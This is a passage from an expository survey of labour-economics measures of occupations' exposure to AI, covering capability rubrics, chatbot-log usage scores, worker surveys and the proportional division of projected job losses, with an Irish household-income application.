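The most widely used capability scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average expertise needs to do it at equal quality. Quality was equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped.

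They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. They also set it high because they guessed that the time saved in practice would be smaller than the ratings implied.

The rubric, or set of rating instructions, has three main categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model would not halve the time | Repairing equipment, giving demonstrations in person |
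| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Translating, editing text or code, summarizing a medium-length document |
| E2 | Additional software built on a language model could halve the time | Searching an organization's own records, summarizing long documents |

A fourth category, E3, covers tasks that need the model to handle images, but the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis. E2 is broad because it requires only that the additional software be easy to imagine. The examples the researchers gave raters included negotiating contracts and prescribing allergy medicine, though they noted that a person would still have to make the final decision on prescriptions.

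People applied the rubric, and so did GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The researchers rated many tasks and activities themselves, and contractors experienced in reviewing language models' output rated others. Both groups knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged work they had never done. They also mostly rated O*NET's general work activities without seeing the occupation. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" can describe a casino cashier handing over cash or an online merchant sending an email, and only the merchant's version suits a chatbot. GPT-4 avoided this problem because it rated every task together with its occupation.

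GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases. Each labelled only about 15% of tasks E1, and two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's and the humans' E1 labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally, so the raters agreed better on whether AI could help at all than on whether a chatbot would be enough. The two sets of labels were not fully independent, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels.

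As a different check, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares exposure scores from simulated work with scores from a rubric. When moderately exposed work counts, both sets of scores are highest in occupations that rely on writing, reading and speaking. When only highly exposed work counts, the rubric's scores are closely related to programming, but the simulated scores are barely related to any particular skill. Rubrics may therefore be more reliable for finding work that AI can help with than for identifying the most exposed occupations.

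### One occupation under three totals

Eloundou and colleagues combined the categories into three totals. The first, α (alpha), counts only E1 tasks. The second, β (beta), gives an E2 task half the weight of an E1 task, and ζ (zeta) counts the two equally:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

E1 and E2 here are the percentages of an occupation's tasks in each category. For survey researchers, who design and analyse opinion polls, the human ratings give an α of 75.0% and a β of 84.4%. The difference of 9.4 points is half of E2, so E2 is about 18.8% and ζ is about 93.8%. These percentages fit an occupation with 16 tasks, of which 12 are E1, three are E2 and one is E0.

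The same calculation for interpreters and translators changes the order of the two occupations:

| Total | Weight of E2 | Survey researchers | Interpreters and translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| β | 0.5 | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| ζ | 1 | 93.8% | About 88% |

Interpreters are slightly more exposed if only a chatbot counts, and survey researchers are more exposed if the additional software counts too.

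The choice of score matters much more for some other groups. In GPT-4's ratings, occupations that need at most a year of preparation, such as bank tellers and hospital orderlies, have an average α of 0.12. Those that need the most preparation, such as lawyers and pharmacists, have an average of 0.13. If each occupation's rate of job loss were proportional to its α, the two groups would lose jobs at about the same rate. Under ζ, the averages are 0.27 and 0.76, so the lawyers' group would lose jobs at nearly three times the rate of the tellers'.

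The national figures also depend on this choice. Under β, about 19% of American workers were in occupations where more than half of the tasks were exposed. With the human ratings, the share was 3% when only chatbots counted and 49% when all the additional software counted too.

Eloundou and colleagues intended α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. They halved the weight of E2 in β because someone would have to invest in building the software. Reducing the weight is reasonable, but the choice of one half is a convention. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right weight, because it represents how much credit to give for something that does not yet exist. For predicting job losses by a particular date, though, the weight could at least reflect how likely firms are to have the software by then.

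### The spread of tasks within an occupation

Two occupations can have the same average score but differ in how much of each task AI could do. Suppose every task in one occupation scores 0.5, while in a second occupation, half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Both occupations average 0.5. In the second, AI could do half the tasks almost entirely, but employers would still need workers for the rest.

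The ILO's index of exposure to generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) uses both the average of an occupation's task scores and their spread. Pizzinelli and colleagues explain that the 2023 version classed an occupation with a high average and little spread as having potential for automation, because AI could do most of its tasks. It classed one with a low average and a wide spread as having potential for augmentation, because AI could do some tasks while people kept the others. The ILO's 2025 update also uses the spread.

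Unlike most other scores, the update's scores are based on a Polish database of 29,753 tasks. The ILO's researchers had 1,640 workers judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the workers' answers, and a statistical model then predicted scores for the remaining tasks. The researchers averaged the task scores to get scores for the international ISCO occupations. This method avoids converting American codes for use in other countries and, unlike the OpenAI ratings, includes the judgments of people who do the work. But it assumes that clerks everywhere work like Polish clerks, just as scores based on American tasks assume they work like American ones.

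Proportional allocation normally uses only the average, so the two occupations with an average of 0.5 would lose jobs at the same rate. The difference in their spreads gives some reason to expect different rates, but it is uncertain which occupation would lose jobs faster. A wide spread could also lead to job losses if employers can separate the tasks that AI does well and give the rest to fewer people.

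### Which occupations rank high

The two families of scores are broadly similar. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* finds a correlation of 0.83 between AIOE and a task-based score for language models. Eloundou and colleagues reported almost no relationship between their scores and an older version of AIOE, but they had controlled for pay and seven other measures, many of which overlap with AIOE. The correlation without controls better shows whether two scores rank occupations similarly.

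Exposure scores agree partly because they reflect something very general, roughly how relevant AI is to an occupation's cognitive work. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares 11 measures of exposure to AI and related technologies across 207 occupations and finds that this single dimension accounts for 62% of the variation in the measures. A second dimension, which separates measures of augmentation from measures of replacement, accounts for another 15%.

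The occupations at the very top still vary:

| Score | Among the most exposed |
|---|---|
| AIOE, all ten applications | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries |
| AIOE, language modelling only | Telemarketers, university teachers of English, foreign languages and history |
| C-AIOE | Clerical workers |
| Suitability for machine learning | Concierges, mechanical drafters, morticians |
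| Eloundou and colleagues, β, human raters | Survey researchers, writers, interpreters and translators |
| OECD capability gap | Administrative and routine information-processing occupations |

Two task-based scores can rank the same occupation very differently. Animal scientists had the second-lowest suitability for machine learning in 2018, but five years later the human raters put them among the five most exposed occupations on both α and β. Both the technology and the test had changed. The 2018 rubric was used to judge whether a machine could learn the work from data, while the 2023 rubric was used to judge whether a chatbot or related software could halve the time it took. Such a time saving is easier to imagine for someone who writes research reports.

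### Why exposure rises with pay

In most of the newer scores, exposure rises with pay. Felten and colleagues found this for the language-modelling version of AIOE across 708 occupations. In the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, average β rises from 0.06 in occupations that need almost no preparation to 0.47 in those that typically need a bachelor's degree, and then falls to 0.43 in those that need the most preparation.

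The older scores for routine work had a different pattern because rule-following software was better suited to bookkeeping and filing than to higher-paid work such as legal drafting or analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that machine learning can also automate work that people know how to do but cannot fully describe, because it learns from examples instead.

Suitability for machine learning had a slightly negative correlation with pay (−0.14), so learning from examples is not enough to explain the link between exposure and pay. The change after 2018 probably came from language models' skill with text and code, which take up much of the working day in well-paid office jobs. Programming is the skill most strongly associated with higher β, followed by reading comprehension and writing, which are almost equal. Occupations where science and critical thinking are important tend to have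 lower β once other skills are taken into account, which may help to explain why exposure levels off among the most educated workers.

The 2023 rubric puts hands-on and in-person work, much of it poorly paid, in E0, the bottom of the scale. Human raters and GPT-4 found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, roofers' helpers and slaughterers. Robots could expose such work to automation. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that occupations with high exposure to robotics tend to have low exposure to language models. A forecast of job losses from AI that includes robots would therefore need different weights from one that covers only chatbots and software.

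### Ratings from 2023 and agents in 2026

The 2023 ratings reflect what language models could do that year. Raters had to assume that the model could process only 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Software with image capabilities could not process video or extract precise measurements from a picture. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, although the researchers had access to an early version of GPT-4.

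AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, can now plan their work, search the web, and use browsers and office software to complete tasks under a person's direction. Mouchel and colleagues wrote their 2026 rubric for an agent that can use the programs and files the worker is allowed to use. Existing software can now find current facts and summarize long reports. Agents of this kind still cannot handle physical objects, and they would need additional connections to use a company's internal databases.

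An update would therefore move many tasks from E2 to E1. Suppose an occupation has 40% of its tasks in E1, 40% in E2 and 20% in E0. If half of the E2 tasks move to E1, α rises from 40% to 60% and β from 60% to 70%, while ζ stays at 80% because it already included those tasks in full. Other tasks might move from E0 to E1 or E2, which would raise all three totals. Researchers still use the 2023 scores to study employment. That may be reasonable for studying 2023 and 2024, but it is harder to justify for dividing future job losses among occupations.

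The tasks in an occupation also change over time. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in more than nine million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Some of the change came from employers altering the tasks in similar jobs, which a fixed score for each occupation cannot reflect.

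Better AI may eventually make capability scores less useful for dividing job losses. GPT-4's ratings already gave 86 occupations the maximum ζ of 100%, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries, so proportional allocation would give all of them the same rate of loss. If agents learn to do nearly everything people do at a computer, most office occupations will have scores close to the maximum. The scores would still separate office work from roofing, but they would barely help predict whether accountants or journalists would lose more jobs.

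## Scores of where AI is being used

Some economists think a score for studying jobs should record use instead of capability, because an AI system doesn't change jobs unless people use it. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Anthropic agreed with the rating but had not seen anyone use Claude for this task. Laws, specialist software and the need for a person to check the result can keep workplaces from using a capable system.

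Most usage scores come from chatbot logs. The company that runs the chatbot uses a language model to sort a sample of conversations by the kind of work involved.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a score called observed exposure. They start with the tasks that a language model could speed up in theory, with or without additional software, according to the 2023 ratings. They then check which of these tasks appear often enough in work-related use of Claude from August and November 2025, and count the rest as zero.

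Massenkoff and McCrory then weight each task by how people use Claude for it. A task gets full weight if the use is fully automated, for example if a company's software sends customers' questions to Claude and passes on the answers. It gets half weight if a person works on the task with Claude's help. Finally, they average the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by its share of working time.

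The clinic receptionist in the earlier example spends 20% of the week on emails and 30% on patient records. Suppose the logs contain plenty of email work but almost no work on patient records. If people use Claude to draft emails that they then correct, the receptionist's observed exposure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If software answers the emails by itself, it is 0.20. The capability score with the same time weights was 0.35.

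The gap between capability and use is large in the real data too. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but use of Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, worked in occupations that scored zero.

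Proportional allocation assigns no job losses to an occupation with a score of zero. That may be reasonable for cooks, but a zero can also mean that a task is too rare to show up in a sample of conversations.

Anthropic acknowledges that every step involves judgement, including how much use is enough and how much more automated use should count than assisted use. The ranking of occupations barely changed under other choices, but the ratios between scores could still change a lot. For example, giving assisted use a quarter of the weight of automated use, instead of half, would halve the score of an occupation where all the use is assisted and would not change the score of one where all the use is automated.

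As a check, Massenkoff and McCrory compared their score with the BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while the 2023 capability ratings alone showed no such relationship. This supports the score only mildly, because the projections are forecasts.

### Microsoft's Copilot score

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" based on about 100,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024.

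They sorted the Copilot conversations into O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, such as responding to customers' questions, which many occupations share, whereas Anthropic's score uses tasks that belong to particular occupations. If someone asks Copilot to help write an advertisement, the conversation counts towards every occupation that involves writing advertisements, whatever the person's own job. An occupation can therefore score high even if few of its own workers use Copilot, so the score partly measures AI's capability, as inferred from use.

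Each conversation has two sides. If someone asks why a printer keeps jamming, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the chatbot's action is to explain something technical. In 40% of conversations the two sides had no activity in common. Tomlinson and colleagues compute a score for each side and average them:

score for one side = w₁u₁c₁s₁ + w₂u₂c₂s₂ + … + wₙuₙcₙsₙ

For each activity, w is its importance in the occupation, and u is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. The completion rate, c, is the share of the activity's conversations in which the chatbot completed the task. The scope, s, is the share in which it showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. When scoring the chatbot's side, the researchers also reduce the weights to exclude physical work.

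Suppose a shop assistant's job consists of answering customers' questions (weight 0.6) and arranging displays (weight 0.4). If the chatbot completes 80% of conversations about customers' questions and shows enough scope in half of them, that activity adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If almost nobody asks the chatbot about displays, that activity adds nothing and the score stays at 0.24.

A language model judged both completion and scope. The resulting completion rates correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at more than 0.75, which suggests they measure something real. But when people judged completion in a separate set of conversations, they agreed only weakly with the model and with each other.

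Media and communication workers averaged 0.38, while home health aides and nursing assistants averaged 0.04. The scores correlate at 0.73 with the capability scores of Eloundou and colleagues when occupations are weighted by employment. Their correlation with pay is only 0.13, whereas most of the newer capability scores rise clearly with pay. Sales and customer service workers score high on applicability, and many earn little. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because earlier researchers weighted all occupations equally.

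The 0.05% cut-off greatly affects the level of the scores but has little effect on their order, so the researchers recommend using the scores to compare occupations rather than as absolute amounts. Even then, it is safer to rank occupations than to rely on the ratios between their scores, and dividing job losses in proportion to the scores requires those ratios. The BLS nevertheless now uses the score in its own AI exposure categories.

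### Who the chatbot reaches

Chatbot logs leave out everyone who doesn't use the chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026) argue in *Who Uses AI?* that scores built from logs therefore mix how much AI can do in an occupation with how many of its workers use a particular product. Prices, product launches and business contracts all affect who uses a product.

Some occupations' shares of Claude use differ greatly from their shares of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4% of American employment but account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer app and 52% of use through its application programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Food preparation and serving occupations have 8.8% of employment but account for 0.7% of consumer conversations. Usage also changes over time. Between the data releases of December 2024 and February 2026,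 42% of occupations moved to a different quartile of the Claude ranking.

Yin and Ogut put ten versions of usage scores into the same statistical model of American employment from 2015 to 2024, changing only the score. In the eight versions that did not correct the platforms' data for who the users were, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with employment 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points lower after 2022. The smallest estimate came from the first data release for Claude's consumer app and the largest from the latest release for the same app, so a researcher's estimate could almost double depending on which release they used.

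Yin and Ogut also rebuilt observed exposure separately from consumer and API conversations. The consumer version was negatively related to employment and the API version positively related, which they attribute to the products having different users. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than these signs suggest, because the positive estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero and simpler scores based on API conversations gave negative estimates. The products also differ in how they are used, with API use more likely to run automatically.

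The proposed correction divides each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform. An occupation with 10% of conversations and 5% of employment has its score halved. The correction shrank the employment estimate for observed exposure by 93% and the one for Microsoft's score by 42%. It also weakened the link with the BLS projections. Before the correction, projected growth over the decade was 0.70 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in observed exposure. After the correction, it was 0.38 points lower.

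In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, weighting by platform use would send $3.87 billion to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60% of workers have a bachelor's degree. Weighting by employment instead would shift that money towards middle-wage occupations.

But the correction has its own problems. Programmers may be over-represented because AI is especially useful to them, and dividing by over-representation removes the difference that a usage score is meant to record. Yin and Ogut note that if a score is simply an occupation's share of conversations, correcting it leaves only the occupation's share of employment. Their corrected version of observed exposure puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top, all very large occupations. Proportional allocation already multiplies a rate of loss by the number of workers, so weights that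 also rise with size would count size twice.

Yin and Ogut also say that observed exposure weights tasks by their share of conversations, but Anthropic describes a threshold above which extra conversations make no difference. The 93% figure is therefore better as evidence that estimates based on these scores are fragile than as a measure of how biased observed exposure is.

Tomlinson and colleagues anticipated the general objection and offer their threshold as a partial answer. An activity with 5% of use counts no more than one with 0.05%, so heavy use by programmers can't raise the score of programming very far. But a threshold can't account for work that is missing from the data because the people who do it use another product or none.

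*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the Copilot method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people in more than a million companies use. It estimated that 82 to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. In a separate analysis of what users wanted, the paper grouped them by job title rather than by occupations inferred from their conversations. The data cover only Microsoft's customers, and exclude schools, universities and some European users.

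### Asking workers directly

A survey can reach people who don't use AI and ask everyone their occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The respondents came from a commercial panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match official data on demographics, employment and occupations. About 14,000 of the responses came from workers with usable occupation data.

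O\*NET has about 2,000 detailed work activities, too many to ask each worker about, so workers typed in their job title and saw the ten most important activities for that occupation. They ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helped with. Bick and colleagues calculated the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI and, for each activity, the share of people doing it who use generative AI for it.

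These rates make it possible to test how well capability scores predict use. The table gives the percentage of the variation in adoption that each score explains:

| Capability score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 53% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40% | 34% |
| Webb's AI patent score | 23% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 5% | 7% |
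| Suitability for machine learning | 1% | – |

α counts only what a chatbot could do without additional software in 2023. Its weak result fits the idea that newer systems now do much of what once needed that software. Even the best scores leave about half of the variation between occupations unexplained.

Some of the largest gaps between predicted and reported use are in office work. Based on ζ, the predicted rate of generative AI use among receptionists and information clerks is 54%, but only 8% use it. For medical secretaries, the figures are 61% and 17%. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills, less incentive to experiment, or rules about confidential data. Among construction equipment operators, the predicted rate is 20%, but 61% reported using it. Some of these gaps may be noise, because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.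 With a sample that small, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

Adoption is widespread across occupations but usually limited within them. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Over the four rounds, more than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but in about 60% of occupations, weighted by size, fewer than half of the workers used it. Adoption rates were also below 50% for about 97% of tasks, and no task had a rate above 70%.

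Two people in the same occupation often differ in their use of AI. Occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether an individual worker uses generative AI. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it, while the task and the person together explain 44%. An occupation's average, whether it comes from a survey or from logs, doesn't show that some people use AI for much of their work and others avoid it.

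The survey also raises doubts about how companies classify conversations. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written materials, but the occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks for help editing a contract is doing legal drafting, but a classifier without information about the user's job may label the work only as editing. Likewise, designing computer systems makes up 17% of Claude use but 2% of AI use in the survey. Scientists and analysts may be doing some of the programming that raises programmers' observed exposure.

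Yin and Ogut's correction has the same problem, because Claude's logs do not record users' occupations. Their figures for who uses Claude come from the same classification of conversations, so the figures do not cleanly separate programmers' use of Claude from other people's use of it for programming.

The survey is also an imperfect standard. It asks about only ten activities per occupation, so a lawyer may be unable to report using AI for editing. Respondents may also forget small uses or not notice AI inside familiar software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

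### What usage scores miss

The survey and the logs differ most where a company can automate work without involving the worker. Observed exposure is 70% for customer service representatives, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, but only 30% of them said in the survey that they use generative AI. For data entry keyers, the figures are 67% and 27%. The two measures need not match, since observed exposure concerns tasks and the survey concerns people. But Anthropic reports that the main tasks of customer service increasingly appear in its API traffic. If a company's software answers customers directly, its representatives may never use AI themselves.

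This kind of use is especially relevant to job losses, but surveys of workers are poorly suited to finding it. Suppose a call centre gives simple questions to a chatbot, dismisses half its staff and leaves the rest to handle difficult calls without AI. The remaining staff would truthfully say they don't use AI, and those dismissed would no longer be in the occupation. Yin and Ogut similarly consider logs better at showing where AI helps current users than where it replaces workers.

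Anthropic's data have the advantage of including API traffic, but they cover only Claude. The 2024 Copilot score comes from a consumer chatbot, and the workplace data of Counts and colleagues leave out AI features that work directly inside documents and emails. None of these sources measures how many hours of work AI has taken over.

Usage scores also provide little information about which tasks AI will take over later. The Copilot conversations date from before AI agents were common. Even within those nine months, the average score rose, mainly because people used the chatbot for a wider range of work. Someone who uses these scores to divide ten years of job losses among occupations assumes that occupations with little AI use today will still have relatively little in ten years.

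Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how use spreads. Bick and colleagues find signs that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others. By their estimate, a worker who uses AI for 10 percentage points more of their other tasks is 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given task. If use grows mainly this way, occupations that are ahead now may stay ahead, and today's usage scores would be a fair guide for some years. But employers could train clerical staff, or software companies could solve the problem of confidential data. Receptionists' use would then rise from its current 8% towards the 54% that their capability score implies, and a division based on current use would have assigned them far too few losses.

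## The case for dividing job losses in proportion to exposure

Once a researcher has chosen an exposure score and assumed a total number of job losses, proportional allocation needs only one more ingredient, the number of people in each occupation:

jobs lost in an occupation = total loss × (its employment × its score) ÷ (the sum of employment × score over all occupations)

Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers and AI will eliminate 70 of their jobs, or 7%:

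| Occupation | Workers | Score | Workers × score | Jobs lost | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Programmers | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 15 | 15% |
| Nurses | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 15 | 5% |
| Builders | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Multiplying each occupation's number of workers by its score and adding the results gives 280. Clerks account for 160 of that, so they lose 160/280 of the 70 jobs, or 40. Programmers and nurses lose 15 jobs each, because there are three times as many nurses but their score is a third as high. Every occupation's rate of loss is its score multiplied by 0.25 (70/280).

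### Why researchers might use the rule

Dividing job losses in proportion to exposure would be exactly right under a few simple assumptions. Suppose a score is the share of an occupation's working time that AI could take over, and firms automate a quarter of that time in every occupation. Suppose also that customers buy as much as before and employers cut jobs in line with the hours saved. Clerks, with a score of 0.8, would then lose 20% of their jobs. These conditions are unlikely to hold exactly. But someone with no evidence on how adoption or demand differs between occupations has little reason to assume a larger effect in one than in another, so assuming no difference is a reasonable start.

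The proportional rule needs only exposure scores and employment counts, so anyone with both can repeat the calculation. The losses always add up to the assumed total. A more detailed method would need separate estimates, for hundreds of occupations, of how quickly firms will adopt AI and how strongly customers will respond to lower prices. If the scores overstate exposure by the same percentage in every occupation, the proportional rule still gives each occupation the same share of the losses, because each occupation's score multiplied by its employment rises by the same percentage as the sum across all occupations.

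Other researchers have made similar assumptions for other purposes. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimates that 2.5% of American jobs would be at risk if current uses of AI spread across the economy and cut employment in proportion to the efficiency gains. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) includes a calculation in which the logarithm of each occupation's employment falls in proportion to its AI use.

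The logarithmic version gives almost the same answer as the plain rule for small losses, but it has an advantage for large ones because it never assigns an occupation more losses than it has jobs. If the example economy lost 400 jobs instead of 70, the plain rule would assign 229 job losses to the 200 clerks.

### Comparison with an even split

The obvious alternative is a uniform shock, in which every occupation loses 7% of its jobs. The proportional rule will not necessarily do better than this, even if exposure carries some information about job losses.

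Suppose the actual rates of loss are 12% for clerks, 10% for programmers, 6% for nurses and 4.5% for builders, which also adds up to 70 lost jobs. The scores rank the four occupations correctly, but the proportional rule is less accurate than the even split. It is off by 8 percentage points for clerks, 5 for programmers and 4.5 for builders, while the even split is off by 5, 3 and 2.5. Both are off by 1 point for nurses.

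The proportional rule did worse because it exaggerated the differences between occupations. Suppose the actual rates follow this pattern, where b measures how steeply they rise compared with the rule's predictions:

actual rate = 7% + b × (predicted rate − 7%)

The proportional rule is exactly right if b is 1, and the even split is exactly right if b is 0. For values in between, the proportional rule's error is (1 − b) times the gap between the predicted rate and 7%, and the even split's error is b times that gap. The proportional rule is therefore closer only if b is more than one half. If accuracy is measured by the average squared error, weighted by employment, random differences between occupations don't change this condition, because they add the same amount to both errors.

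Some evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that a combination of exposure scores may be more informative than any single score. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) used monthly records from American state unemployment insurance offices from 2010 to 2020 to test how well exposure scores predict the risk of unemployment in each occupation. Individual scores predicted it poorly. A combination of scores did much better, explaining an additional 18% of the variation in risk beyond what education, skills, season and region explained. The data cover earlier kinds of AI, so they cannot show how steeply losses from language models would rise with exposure.

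### The zero point

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking of occupations and the gaps between their scores unchanged, but it changes the division of job losses. If every score in the example rises by 0.2, the rates become:

| Occupation | Original score | Rate of loss | Score plus 0.2 | New rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.8 | 20% | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| Programmers | 0.6 | 15% | 0.8 | 11.7% |
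| Nurses | 0.2 | 5% | 0.4 | 5.8% |
| Builders | 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 2.9% |

Clerks now lose about 29 jobs instead of 40, and builders lose about 12 instead of none.

Adding a constant has the same effect as mixing in some of the even split. The new rates are seven-twelfths of the original rates plus five-twelfths of the uniform 7%. For clerks, that is 11.7% plus 2.9%, or 14.6%. A larger constant brings every rate closer to 7%. The choice of zero point therefore determines how steeply losses rise with exposure, and whether the proportional rule beats the even split.

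The rule needs a score whose zero means that AI causes no job losses. Scores that measure the share of an occupation's tasks a language model can speed up come fairly close, because a zero gives at least some reason to expect no direct losses from language models. Relative indices such as AIOE have no natural zero, so the researcher has to choose one.

### An application to Ireland

Doorley and colleagues, working for Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) and Department of Finance, used the proportional rule in April 2026 to estimate how AI could affect household incomes. They assumed that AI would eliminate 7% of Irish jobs and divided the loss among occupations using C-AIOE, the version of AIOE that is lower where AI seems more likely to assist workers. Goldman Sachs' economists have since combined C-AIOE's measure of complementarity with their own displacement score to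 separate occupations where AI replaces workers from those where it helps them (*The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt*, 2026).

Doorley and colleagues started with C-AIOE scores for 323 occupations and used a British crosswalk to convert them to the international ISCO classification. They then averaged the scores within 39 broader groups, weighting each occupation by its number of employees in the 2022 census. Finer groups would each have contained too few people in the household survey they used. Finally, they rescaled the averages and shifted them so that the lowest was zero.

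The table shows some of the results. The last column applies the rule to the study's original averages, without the shift:

| Occupational group | Average C-AIOE | Shifted score | Jobs lost in the study | Jobs lost without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 5.67 | 3.83 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Customer services clerks | 5.30 | 3.10 | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Information technology professionals | 5.20 | 2.90 | 13.7% | 8.1% |
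| Business and administration professionals | 4.96 | 2.43 | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| Sales workers | 4.69 | 1.90 | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | 4.54 | 1.60 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Teaching professionals | 4.29 | 1.11 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Building trades, except electricians | 3.80 | 0.14 | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Health professionals | 3.73 | 0 | 0.0% | 5.8% |

Keyboard clerks have the highest rate of loss, but Ireland has only about 15,000 of them, so they lose about 2,700 jobs. The 155,000 business and administration professionals lose nearly 18,000. Street vendors and similar workers have the second-highest rate, at 17.3%, which is hard to believe, but the group is too small to affect the totals much.

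Without the shift, rates of loss would range only from 5.8% to 8.9%, which is close to an even split. Those figures are no more correct than the shifted ones, because C-AIOE has no natural zero. But health professionals lose no jobs only because the shift sets the lowest group's score to zero. Any group with the lowest score would have lost none, however much of its work AI could do.

The zero point also depends on how finely the researchers group occupations. Construction supervisors score about 3.5, below the average for health professionals, but they belong to a broader group of technicians that loses 4.5% of its jobs. If the zero point were 3.5 instead of 3.73, health professionals would lose 1.6% of their jobs and keyboard clerks 15.5%.

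### From job losses to household incomes

The study also includes a wage shock and a capital income shock. People who keep their jobs get an average pay rise of 2.6%, with larger rises in occupations where AI complements workers more. The return on savings and investments, other than rented property, rises by 0.4 percentage points. Doorley and colleagues assumed an initial return of about 1%, so income from these assets rises by about 40%.

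The researchers fed the three shocks into SWITCH, the ESRI's model of the Irish tax and welfare system, which calculates each household's taxes, benefits and disposable income. The model used 2025 tax and benefit rules and a 2022 household survey, with incomes adjusted to 2025 levels. Within each occupational group, they chose at random who would lose their jobs, and they averaged the results over 50 draws. They assumed these people had been out of work for more than nine months and had used up their contribution-based unemployment benefits.

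People in richer households are more likely to lose their jobs. About 0.7% of people in the poorest tenth of households become unemployed, compared with more than 5% in each of the two richest tenths. This is partly because well-paid occupations tend to have higher exposure scores and partly because poorer households contain fewer workers. Pay rises for those still in work are fairly even across the income distribution, while the extra capital income goes mostly to the richest tenth.

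Income before taxes and benefits falls by an amount equal to about 1% of disposable income in the poorest tenth of households and 6% in the second-richest tenth. The richest tenth loses slightly less because of its capital income. Taxes and benefits offset nearly all of the loss for the poorest fifth and about half at the top.

Inequality rises even though richer households lose more on average. The averages group households by their income before the shock, so they don't show that some well-off households fall to the bottom of the income distribution when someone loses a job, while others gain from higher pay. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, reflects households' incomes after the shock. It rises by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points in the scenarios the researchers tried.

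### The study's sensitivity checks

Doorley and colleagues compared their results with a uniform shock, in which every occupation had the same rate of job loss and the same pay rise. Losses rose more steeply with household income when they used the exposure scores. Dividing job losses in proportion to exposure therefore affects who loses income. But even a uniform shock would affect rich households more often than poor ones, because rich households contain more workers. The comparison also changes how pay rises are divided, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing job losses by exposure.

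In another check, they divided the job losses using the benchmark-based index by Songül Tolan and colleagues, but still used complementarity to divide the pay rises. The results by household income were very similar. This suggests the income results do not depend on the details of C-AIOE. It is weaker evidence about particular occupations, since two indices can give different losses for accountants and programmers but similar losses for the richest tenth of households. The check also does not test the proportional rule, because both versions use it.

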